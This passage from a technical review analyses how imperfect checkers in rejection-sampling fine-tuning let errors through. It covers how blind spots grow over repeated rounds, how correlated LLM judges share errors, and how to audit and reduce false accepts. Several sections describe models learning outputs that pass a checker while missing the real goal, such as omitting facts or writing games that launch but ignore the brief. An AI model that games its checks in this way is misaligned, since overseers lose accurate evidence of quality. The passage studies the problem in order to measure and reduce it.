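In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues at New York University and the utility Con Edison trained a model to rewrite contract clauses that another party was likely to reject. They first trained a classifier to predict whether a clause would be acceptable, then used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The share of rewritten clauses that the classifier rated acceptable rose from 67.5% to 81.9%.

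The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so this result can't reveal errors that the classifier misses. The classifier was right on 84.7% of 430 real revisions. Topollai and colleagues acknowledge that their system struggles with changes to budgets and milestone dates, which can be the most important part of a clause. A rewritten clause could therefore contain the wrong budget and still count as a success.

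### Scoring a clause by its worst defect

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, tested for errors that well-written text can hide. They had four small commercial models write clauses of 22 types for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. A panel of three language models scored each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to cause litigation) on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness, allocation of risk and formal drafting quality.

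A clause's final score is the worst of its nine scores, not their average. If the invented liability clause scored 4 for allocation of risk and 1 on everything else, its final score would be 4, even though its average would be an almost perfect 1.3. By this standard, 41% of the 8,869 clauses were ready to use or generally safe, 36% were ambiguous or risky, and 23% had serious problems. The models did best on fitting the scenario, internal coherence and formal drafting. Regulatory compliance and allocation of risk were among their weakest areas.

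GPT-5.4 Nano, the strongest of the four models, wrote a clause that capped a provider's liability at the fees paid but left out exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. The invented clause has exceptions, but they cover too much. A rule that only checks whether exceptions are present would reject the first clause and accept the second.

These results suggest that checks of form miss many legal defects, but they don't measure how many. Narayanan and Singh didn't run a rule-based checker on the same clauses or train a model on the ones that passed. Their prompts targeted 34 known kinds of failure, so ordinary requests might produce fewer problems. The scorers were language models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had written some of the clauses. The study design included human review of about a tenth of the outputs, but the researchers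 left measuring agreement between raters to future work.

Using the worst score as an RFT filter would reject some sound clauses. If a judge wrongly gave a sound clause a severe score on each of the nine dimensions 5% of the time, independently of the others, the filter would reject 37% of sound clauses. It would also still accept the invented clause if the judge missed the words "any breach", because none of the nine scores would reflect the defect.

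## Do repeated rounds of filtering and training enlarge the blind spot?

Repeated rounds can enlarge the blind spot, but only while the checker still rejects some outputs. Each round starts from any shift that filtering caused in the previous one, and whether that shift keeps growing depends on what the new model learns from the accepted outputs.

### Terse and full drafts over several rounds

In the earlier example, filtering out unsupported claims raised omissions from 25% to 28%, because terse drafts omit more facts but make fewer unsupported claims than full ones.

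Suppose each new model writes terse and full drafts in the same proportions as the filtered data, but within each style makes each of the two errors as often as before.

| Model | Terse drafts | Omissions | Unsupported claims | Accepted | Flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 54% |
| After round 1 | 60% | 28% | 22% | 78% | 54% |
| After round 2 | 69% | 30.8% | 19.2% | 80.8% | 54% |
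| After round 3 | 77% | 33.1% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 54% |
| After many rounds | 100% | 40% | 10% | 90% | 54% |

Terse drafts pass 90% of the time and full ones 60%, so each round multiplies the ratio of terse to full drafts by 1.5. The omission rate approaches 40%, the rate among terse drafts. The acceptance rate climbs from 75% towards 90%, which looks like steady progress, but the share of flawless drafts never changes because omissions replace other errors.

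The result depends on the model learning the style of the accepted drafts but not their lack of unsupported claims. If it copied the accepted drafts in every respect, omissions would stay at 28%. If training instead halved the rate of unsupported claims within each style every round, omissions would level off at about 30%, and the share of flawless drafts would rise to about 70%. Real models may at first be closer to the case where omissions keep growing. After Liu and colleagues trained a model to imitate preferred summaries, it still made almost as many contradicted claims as before, so a second round of filtering would still have had many to remove.

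With the careful and careless drafts from the earlier section, where the two errors tend to occur together, further rounds would lower omissions from 22% to 19% and eventually to 10%.

Finally, no data comes from outside the loop. If half of each round's training data were an even mix of terse and full drafts from outside, omissions would level off just below 28%. Accepting equal numbers of terse and full drafts would keep omissions at 25%, but the developer would first have to notice that style matters.

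### Games that run but miss the brief

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* reports three rounds of RFT in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video-game projects from one-paragraph briefs. The checker accepted a project if it launched in the game engine without errors, but did not test whether the game matched the brief. A separate judge, not used for filtering, compared the code with the brief.

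The table shows results on 25 briefs for game types that were not in the training data. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Launch, per 100 projects | Launch and fit the brief, per 100 | Launching projects that miss the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RFT | 8.8 | 5.0 | 43% |
| After round 1 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 46% |
| After round 2 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 60% |
| After round 3 | 42.2 | 14.4 | 66% |

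The rounds were worthwhile because the model produced nearly three times as many good games, but the share of contaminated projects among those that passed the checker rose from 43% to 66%. The first round added 4.8 launching projects per 100, half of which fitted the brief, while the third added 11.3 per 100, fewer than a fifth of which did.

One possible reason is that the model learned to write simpler games that launch reliably but leave out parts of the brief. Another is that later models could produce launchable games for harder briefs, which are also harder to satisfy. The totals are consistent with both explanations. The judge also approved only 19 of the 25 reference games, so it probably wrongly rejected some of the games counted as misses.

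The researchers may have limited any drift by keeping 111 reference projects in the data throughout and by training each new model from the original base model instead of the previous one.

The rounds also needed a reasonably strict checker to help at all. A weaker check, which only opened the project and ignored most errors, accepted 887 of 888 projects. After one round with this check, 8.6% of the new model's projects launched cleanly, about the same as before training.

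Even with an exact checker, training can lose some of the original model's abilities. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran three rounds on string-transformation puzzles. The model improved, but its gains did not accelerate, and it did not collapse. It beat the original when each had a normal number of attempts, but the original overtook it when each had many attempts per puzzle. This happened in all four training runs on both sets of puzzles. A likely explanation is that training made common solutions more common and some rare ones rarer. The game experiment did not show this reversal, but it compared the models only up to 32 attempts per brief.

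### Why early rounds can help and later ones harm

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed repeated filtering in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The model first estimates the weights from a small set of real data. In each round it generates new examples, the checker accepts some of them, and the model estimates the weights again from the accepted examples alone. The checker has its own estimate of the weights, c, and accepts a generated value y for features x if

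|y − x·c| ≤ r × ‖x‖ + s

Here x·c is the value that the checker's estimate predicts, ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector, and s allows for ordinary noise. The checker's bias is the distance between c and the true weights. A smaller r makes the checker more selective.

Suppose a model is learning a single unknown number whose true value is 10. The checker estimates it as 11 and accepts anything from 8 to 14. The model has seen little data, so its first estimate is 7. It generates values around 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and its next estimate is the average of the accepted values. With unlimited samples, the rounds go as follows.

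| Model's estimate | Error | Share of its values accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (from real data) | 3.0 | 31% |
| 9.3 (after round 1) | 0.7 | 73% |
| 10.1 (after round 2) | 0.1 | 83% |
| 10.5 (after round 3) | 0.5 | 85% |
| 11.0 (after many rounds) | 1.0 | 87% |

The early rounds help because the checker's estimate is better than the model's. The filter removes most of the low values, which raises the average. But it keeps removing more low values than high ones after the average passes the true value of 10. The removals balance only when the average reaches 11, so the estimate settles there. The acceptance rate keeps rising even as the estimate moves away from the true value.

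Yi and colleagues prove that the model's estimate converges to the checker's estimate if the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round. The checker's selectivity changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. If the checker is unbiased, the model approaches the truth. If the checker has a small bias, the model may improve and then level off or get worse, and if the bias is large, the model ends up worse than it began. In the single-number example, many rounds reduce the error from 3 to 1, but stopping after the second round would have left a smaller error.

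Without a checker, the average has no tendency to rise or fall, and each round adds sampling noise. The improvement therefore comes from the information in the checker's verdicts, not from the extra data.

This checker is biased about a property it tests, whereas a checker with a blind spot doesn't test the property at all. The theorem supports the more general point that the checker increasingly determines the model's final behavior as the influence of the original data fades. It doesn't predict the 40% omission rate in the terse-draft example, where omissions rise only because they are more common in drafts that pass.

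### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues also tested repeated filtering on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small image generator on 500 real images and then ran 40 rounds. In each round, a checker scored how real the generated images looked, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each digit. The checker had learned from about 60,000 real images, so its scores contained information the generator had never received.

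They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. The generator improved quickly for about 15 rounds and then slowed. The best version reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all the real images. Without a checker, the images became much worse. Checkers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weakest could make the generator worse.

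The researchers give two reasons for the remaining gap. The generator had seen only 500 real images, and filtering could not restore the full variety of the collection. The checker also tended to reject the kinds of digits that were hard to generate, so easier digits made up more of the data, much as terse drafts did in the invented example.

A second measure, which depends partly on how well the generator reconstructs images, could start to worsen after about ten rounds while FID was still improving. A developer who followed only FID would have missed this decline. The checker judged how realistic an image looked, which is closer to what FID measures.

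### When an imperfect filter is good enough

Training on a model's unfiltered outputs can produce a worse model, a problem known as model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) found that even an imperfect filter can prevent it. The paper studied only one round of retraining, so its finding does not cover repeated rounds.

Their theory covers simple classifiers that choose between two labels. With unlimited data, the new classifier becomes perfect if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

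breakdown point = 1 / (1 + false-accept rate ÷ share of good outputs accepted)

The checker in the first section accepted 25% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones, which gives a breakdown point of 78%. Below that point, the contamination share is under 50%. Above it, the classifier learns the opposite of the right answer.

In the theory, wrong labels do so little harm because there are only two labels, and a majority of correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones. When a model learns to write clinical notes, good examples don't cancel bad ones in this way. If 28% of its training notes omit an important fact, it can learn to write both kinds of note.

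In practice, the change was more gradual. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers performed worse than the original. Filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. The new model began to outperform the original at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that accepts every good answer and just over half of the bad ones.

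A stronger model is not always a better filter. In another experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers used different models to select which ones to train on. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model that outperformed the original.

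Each model selected the summaries to which it gave the highest probability, without judging them in words. Llama-2 probably favoured examples that were easy for it to learn. The selected summaries also covered articles that were not in its original training data, which may have helped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about LLM judges that follow written instructions. It also measured quality by counting words shared with a human summary, so it can't show whether self-selection made important omissions more common.

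### Strictness and variety

A checker can also be unbiased but tolerant. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a regression problem in which the checker knows the true value and accepts any output within a fixed tolerance of it. The tolerance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't pull the model towards a wrong value. Errors allowed in only one direction would not cancel out.

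How much each round helps depends on the tolerance relative to the random variation in the model's outputs. Write δ for the tolerance and σ for the standard deviation of this variation. If δ/σ is small enough and the checker accepts enough outputs, then after T rounds

expected squared error ≤ (2(δ/σ)⁴ / 9)ᵀ × initial squared error + sampling error

Halving the tolerance makes the factor in brackets sixteen times smaller, so the initial error disappears much faster. The sampling error remains, but it shrinks with more samples and doesn't build up over rounds. If the tolerance is large compared with the variation, removing a fixed proportion of the initial error takes a number of rounds at least proportional to (δ/σ)².

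Selection can't correct a model whose outputs hardly vary. For example, if the model always predicts 7 when the answer is 10, a strict checker rejects every attempt, so the accepted data come mostly from questions the model already answers well. But too much variation makes the accepted data noisier and reduces the number of outputs that pass.

Stricter checking isn't always better either, partly because it leaves fewer examples to train on. It can also do harm when training updates only some of a model's weights, as many fine-tuning methods do to save resources. The frozen weights keep their errors, which affect both the outputs that pass and the values the other weights learn.

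Sheen and Zhou tested a single update on real data and didn't repeat it over several rounds. They used a linear model that predicted how similar people would judge two sentences to be. The checker accepted a predicted score if it was within a set tolerance of the human one. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance and an intermediate amount of random variation, whether they updated all the weights or half of them. Human similarity scores are noisy, which may explain part of the benefit of a looser tolerance.

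### False accepts from stronger models

Even when the checker's rule stays fixed, as in the theories above, its false-accept rate can change as the model changes. To measure this, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o-mini check GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes without giving it the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong solutions by the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those by the 14-billion-parameter model. The rates for the three largest models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, were too close to rank.

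Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler mistakes. If so, each successful round of RFT could make the remaining errors harder for the same checker to detect. However, they compared separate models, not versions of one model after successive rounds.

Exact matching against the answer key may also exaggerate the increase. It marked even the strongest models wrong on about 70 of 300 grade-school problems, which seems high. If some of those answers were right but in an unexpected form, GPT-4o-mini was correct to accept them. Such cases would make up a larger share of a stronger model's apparent errors, because it makes fewer real ones.

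On hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1, a stronger checker, accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it also rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

These rates imply that about 4% of the solutions accepted by GPT-4.1 would be wrong, compared with at least 21% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1, the stronger checker, could therefore be worth using to filter training data despite its false rejects, since a false reject in RFT often only means drawing another sample. In the system Rajput and colleagues studied, every false reject costs money because each rejected question goes to an expensive model.

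### A steady error estimate while the model gets worse

Rajput and colleagues also trained the small model in a loop that was almost the reverse of RFT. When the checker rejected an answer, a stronger teacher model wrote a replacement. The user received the replacement, and the small model trained on it.

With the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the checker's estimate of the error in delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true error stayed near 13%. The system delivered only answers that the checker had accepted or the teacher had written, so rechecking them with the same checker could reveal little.

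The increase doesn't show that RFT enlarges a blind spot. The loop never improved the small model with any teacher the researchers tried. Training on corrections to the hardest problems, written in another model's style, made the small model worse and eventually broke its answer format. Each experiment also used only one random seed, so another run could change differently from round to round. The large gap between the checker's estimate and the true error is the more reliable finding.

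Because no real loop improved the model, their prediction about a successful one rests on theory and simulation. They divide the model's errors into visible ones, which the checker rejects, and hidden ones, which it accepts. Training reduces the visible errors directly and changes the hidden ones as follows:

new hidden errors = old hidden errors − g × reduction in visible errors + a × old hidden errors

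The term with g represents general improvement that also removes some hidden errors. The term with a represents training on false accepts, which teaches the model to repeat them. If both are zero, the share of answers with hidden errors stays at its original level, the model's error rate times the checker's false-accept rate. If only g is positive, the share settles at a lower level. If a is positive, the share can grow.

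In a simulation of a simple classifier over eight rounds, with 20 random seeds, the checker accepted every answer in a region covering 70% of possible inputs. Hidden errors initially made up 33% of delivered answers. Training on corrections alone reduced the delivered error to 25%, while training on both corrections and accepted answers reduced it to 30%. The checker's own estimate of the error was about 5% in both cases.

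In the simulation, recycling accepted answers therefore made the loop less effective but did not enlarge the blind spot. Rajput and colleagues had suggested that it might push the error above its starting level, but this didn't happen. Both versions differ from plain RFT in having a teacher that corrects rejected outputs.

The floor also comes partly from the simulation's design, as the researchers acknowledge, because nothing corrects mistakes in the region where the checker accepts everything. That region stays the same in every round, whereas a language model's mistakes can change as it learns, and the checker's false-accept rate can change with them.

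## How can a blind spot be measured and reduced?

A developer needs information from outside the checker to measure its blind spot. Experts can read a sample of the outputs, or the developer can plant errors and count how many the checker catches. Running the same checker again can't expose the blind spot, and neither can its acceptance rate, which can rise while the outputs get worse. Most remedies also depend on new information, so a second checker that misses the same errors as the first adds little.

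### Auditing accepted and rejected outputs

Auditing accepted outputs gives the contamination share, but estimating the checker's error rates also requires auditing rejected outputs. Suppose a checker accepted 6,400 outputs and rejected 3,600, and experts read 300 of each. They find 47 bad outputs among the accepted ones and 50 good outputs among the rejected ones. Scaling these counts to all 10,000 outputs gives an estimate that the checker accepted about 1,000 of 4,000 bad outputs, a false-accept rate of 25%, and rejected about 600 of 6,000 good ones, a false-reject rate of 10%.

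Contamination tends to rise with the number of attempts a prompt needed, so the developer should record that number, group the accepted outputs by it, and sample each group separately. A random sample of 300 outputs might include only a few from the hardest prompts. In this invented audit, experts read 100 accepted outputs from each of three groups.

| Attempts until one passed | Accepted outputs | Bad outputs in 100 audited | Estimated bad outputs |
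|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 5 | 400 |
| 2–4 | 1,500 | 20 | 300 |
| 5 or more | 500 | 45 | 225 |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 925 |

The estimated contamination share is about 9%. Dividing the 70 bad outputs by the 300 audited would give 23%, which is far too high because the audit oversampled hard prompts. Experts could remove almost a quarter of the bad outputs by checking all 500 outputs in the table's third group, which make up 5% of the data.

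The audit of rejected outputs should also cover easy and hard prompts separately. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

Experts should grade accepted and rejected outputs mixed together, without knowing the checker's verdicts, and note what is wrong with each bad output. Some outputs need a second reader, because experts miss errors too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 42 mathematical solutions in which expert annotators had marked every step correct. Five were invalid. Four of these contained a false step, and the other left out half of the proof.

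An audit also goes out of date when the model changes. In the study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers the checker accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers got stronger. A developer who runs several rounds of RFT therefore needs a new audit in each round.

### How many outputs to read

If a share p of the accepted outputs is bad, a random sample of n contains no bad outputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the contamination share after a clean audit:

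upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 checked outputs contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. With 100 outputs it is 3%, and with 30 it is almost 10%. Even a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 bad outputs in a dataset of 100,000.

The bound applies only to the population that the experts sampled. If 5% of the outputs come from hard prompts, a random sample of 300 includes about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 gives a bound of 18% for hard prompts. The formula also assumes that the experts notice every bad output. If they notice 80%, the bound for 300 outputs rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

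If experts find 15 bad outputs in 300, they can estimate contamination at 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. Measuring an improvement takes far more reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new filter has lowered contamination from 5% to 3%, they would need to read about 1,500 outputs from each filter.

### Scoring planted errors by class

Some errors are too rare for an audit of this size to measure. A developer can instead take outputs that experts consider correct, add one known error to each, and see how many the checker rejects. The test should also include the unaltered outputs, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

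A checker should be scored separately on each class of error. Suppose a checker of clinical notes catches 90 of 100 altered facts and 0 of 50 omissions. Its overall catch rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%, which describes neither class. The overall rate also depends on how many errors of each kind the developer planted. With 100 omissions instead of 50, the same checker would score 45%.

The average would also mislead a developer about the filtered data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 notes, of which 100 have an altered fact and another 100 have an omission. A 60% detection rate suggests that 80 of these notes will get through. In fact 110 will, and 100 of them will have an omission. (The 0 out of 50 is itself a sample, but by the same formula as before, the checker probably catches fewer than 6% of omissions.)

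Planted errors can test a checker only on the kinds of error that somebody thought of, and they may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. An audit can reveal new kinds of error, and the developer can then plant more examples of them.

### A second look at rejected outputs

The remedy that takes the least compute addresses false rejects. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter checker that runs only when a rule-based checker has rejected an answer. It takes the question, the answer key and the model's answer, and predicts whether the rejection was a mistake. Its training data included real false rejects and artificial ones, such as correct answers rewritten in a different notation.

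Xu and colleagues tested it in reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another, while training cost rose by about 6%. Much of the gain came from the researchers' own benchmark of hard-to-check answers, where the first model improved from 58.6% to 68.7%. They chose the 5,000 training questions because the rule-based checker had wrongly rejected answers to them, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

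RFT could benefit most on prompts that would otherwise drop out. Early in a training run on difficult questions, the rule-based checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of the prompts. When larger language models re-marked the answers, that share fell to 35%.

A checker that only reverses rejections can't remove false accepts and may add more. Suppose the first checker accepts 54 good outputs and 10 bad ones, and rejects 6 good ones and 30 bad ones. If a second checker then accepts five of the rejected good outputs and two of the rejected bad ones, the share of bad outputs in the data rises from 15.6% to 16.9%, even though most of the added outputs are good. The increase could be larger on hard prompts, where almost all rejected outputs are bad. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported TinyV's false-accept rate.

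### When two checkers share a blind spot

To reduce false accepts, a developer can require two checkers to accept each output. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each accepts a share e of bad outputs and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share of bad outputs that both accept = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Take 60 good and 40 bad outputs again, and two checkers that each accept 25% of bad outputs and reject 10% of good ones.

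| Errors of the two checkers | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Contamination share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker only | 54 | 10 | 15.6% |
| Independent | 48.6 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 50.8 | 5.5 | 9.8% |
| Identical | 54 | 10 | 15.6% |

A second checker can make the data worse. If both checkers accept the same bad outputs but wrongly reject good ones independently, 48.6 good outputs and 10 bad ones pass both, which raises contamination to 17.1%.

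LLM judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

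Nine judges provide only 2.2 effective votes, and at this correlation adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the judges also provided only about two effective votes when they compared pairs of answers.

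More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

Studies disagree about whether mixing model families helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to validate labels for online shopping, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every single judge. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Adding weaker open-weight judges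 to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different providers.

The number of effective votes is therefore a poor guide for choosing which checkers to combine. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. Deliberately planted errors, grouped by class, could serve the same purpose. A checker that looks for unsupported claims and one that looks for required facts miss different errors, even if the same language model runs both.

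### Weighting many weak checkers

Weaver, a system that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe, gives more accurate checkers more weight. It combines up to 33 reward models and LLM judges and needs only a few labelled questions, because it infers each checker's accuracy mostly from how often pairs of checkers agree. If the checkers err independently, then

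share both accept = share good × T₁ × T₂ + share bad × F₁ × F₂

T is the share of good outputs that a checker accepts, and F is its false-accept rate. Each pair of checkers gives such equations, and Weaver computes the values of T and F that best fit them.

Shared errors distort these estimates. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and two checkers each accept 90% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept 43.6% of all outputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 49.2%, and solving the equation for two equally accurate checkers gives a false-accept rate of 17% instead of 25%. The method counts some of their shared errors as evidence of accuracy, so checkers with a common blind spot can get too much weight.

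Even so, Weaver chose answers well. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver's choice was right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer and 91.9% for a perfect checker. Running all the checkers takes a lot of computation. A 400-million-parameter model trained to copy Weaver's scores kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by 99.97%, but it would also copy Weaver's blind spots.

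Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of additional checkers to biases the checkers share on hard examples. Weaver also performed poorly on a difficult mathematics set where few of the answers were correct. The researchers measured only whether the chosen answer was right, so the results don't show whether its reasoning was sound, and they didn't train a model on the answers Weaver chose.

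### Learning rules from labelled mistakes

An audit produces labelled mistakes, which a developer can use to write better rules. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates this step. A language model first writes several small sets of checks in Python. The system runs a set on labelled outputs and shows the same model some of the false accepts and false rejects. The model diagnoses the errors, then edits the code in a second call. After 20 such steps, the system returns the most accurate set, which has between one and six checks.

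Suppose experts have marked notes that omit an allergy. The system might add a rule that a note must mention an allergy whenever the transcript does. This rule would catch the missing penicillin allergy but not a missing dose. To add a rule for doses, the system would need some labelled notes that lack one. The labels must come from experts or another trusted source, because rules based on the original checker's labels would have the same blind spot.

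The checks improved greatly on the labelled outputs that guided the search. On one benchmark of function calls, the F1 of the checks that GPT-5.4 wrote rose from 30.1 to 85.1. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested these checks on another model's answers, the F1 was 49.7 both before and after the search. Checks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro transferred better, with an F1 of 96.4 on the original outputs and 74.3 on the new ones. Both sets of answers were to the same questions, so it is unclear how well the checks would work on new questions.

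Python rules always give the same verdict on the same input, but they rely on a language model to extract the fields they need, such as the final answer, and the model can make mistakes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using the learned checks to filter data, but they didn't test this.

### Directing limited expert review

If experts can read only part of the data, an automatic system can choose what they read. Nie and colleagues designed theirs, OSVerify, for mathematical research, where good solutions are rare and valuable. They fix the false-reject rate at a low level, such as 5%, and then try to reject as many bad solutions as possible. The system works in four steps:

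1. A proposer model divides the solution into parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part.
2. A validator model takes one proposed error at a time and decides 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received.
4. The system rejects the solution if its score reaches a threshold, and experts read the rest.

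The division of labour helps because checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. At a 5% false-reject rate on university competition problems, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of bad solutions, while a vote among 16 ordinary judgments by the same model rejected 38.4%. Across the tests, OSVerify reduced the number of bad solutions left for experts by an average of 46%, and by 57% after the researchers trained the validator.

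If one solution in 20 is good, experts would read about 13 solutions to find each good one after filtering by the vote, and about 7 after filtering by OSVerify. But 86% of the solutions that pass OSVerify would still be bad, so a filter that protects rare good solutions is unsuitable as the only filter for RFT. If good outputs are plentiful, a developer can reject more of them to remove more bad ones.

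The researchers set the thresholds for these comparisons on the test solutions themselves. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold on 100 other valid solutions, and OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 bad solutions and 2 of 50 good ones. On one benchmark, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution, far more than a simple judge would need. However, raising the number of ordinary judgments from 16 to 64 brought no improvement, so more votes wouldn't make a simple judge perform as well.

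OSVerify can't reject a solution for an error that its proposer didn't raise. On one benchmark, training the validator brought no gain because the proposer had become the limiting factor. All the tests used mathematics, so they don't show whether a proposer would flag a missing allergy. Within mathematics, OSVerify can find errors that other reviewers missed. With stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held.

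Directed review can also work better than random review when it supplies labels for training. Gupta and Joshi cite a reinforcement learning study that obtained correct labels for 20% of its problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A developer still needs a separate random audit to estimate contamination across the whole dataset, because a sample of suspicious-looking outputs will give too high an estimate.

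### Leaving faulty steps out of the training loss

The remedies above accept or reject whole outputs. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning instead keeps the output and sets the training loss to zero on the steps that look wrong. These steps remain in the context, so the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

Slinko and colleagues reported a gain over plain RFT from masking suspicious steps in failed runs. The share of issues resolved rose from 30.9% to 32.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points for the difference. The critic, Claude Sonnet 4, cost $660 for 5,000 runs.

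That result concerns the runs that RFT discards, but reducing a blind spot means masking faulty steps in the runs that passed. When Slinko and colleagues also did this, the share of issues resolved fell to 29.4%. The critic's errors may explain the decline. On 444 expert-labelled steps, it identified only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. In passing runs, where fewer steps are harmful, an even larger share of the flagged steps were probably harmless.

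*SWE-Lego* (2026) got a better result with a simpler rule. It searches terminal output for error messages and masks the action that caused each one, except when the model was running tests or deliberately reproducing a bug. This raised performance by more than 2 points. An error message is strong evidence that an action failed, but wrong code changes often produce none. Masking also can't help with omissions, because a fact missing from a note leaves no words to mask.

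### Capping attempts and adding expert examples

A developer can reduce contamination without a new checker by limiting the number of attempts per prompt. In the earlier example, half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the model succeeds on 50% of attempts at the easy ones and 5% of attempts at the hard ones. The checker accepts 5% of bad outputs, and the developer keeps the first output that passes on each prompt.

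| Attempts allowed | Contamination share | Good outputs per 100 hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 10 |
| 8 | 21% | 29 |
| No limit | 27% | 51 |

The cap again works only by removing hard prompts. Models can lose more from missing hard problems than from some wrong solutions, so a strict cap may do more harm than good. The developer could instead keep sampling and send late successes to experts, who would find that almost half of them are bad.

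Experts can also write examples that show the model something it never produces, which no filter can do. If 28% of filtered notes omit an important fact and 5% of expert notes do, replacing a quarter of the filtered notes with expert ones lowers the overall omission rate to about 22%. The improvement depends on the experts avoiding the error, and audits have found many missing facts in clinicians' notes. Models also learn less easily from text unlike their own, so the trained model may improve less than the data does.

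The game-writing experiment didn't include a comparison without the reference projects, so it can't show what they contributed. A direct test would keep the dataset size fixed and vary the share of expert-written examples. Experts would then count the errors from the blind spot in each trained model's outputs, without knowing which model wrote which output.
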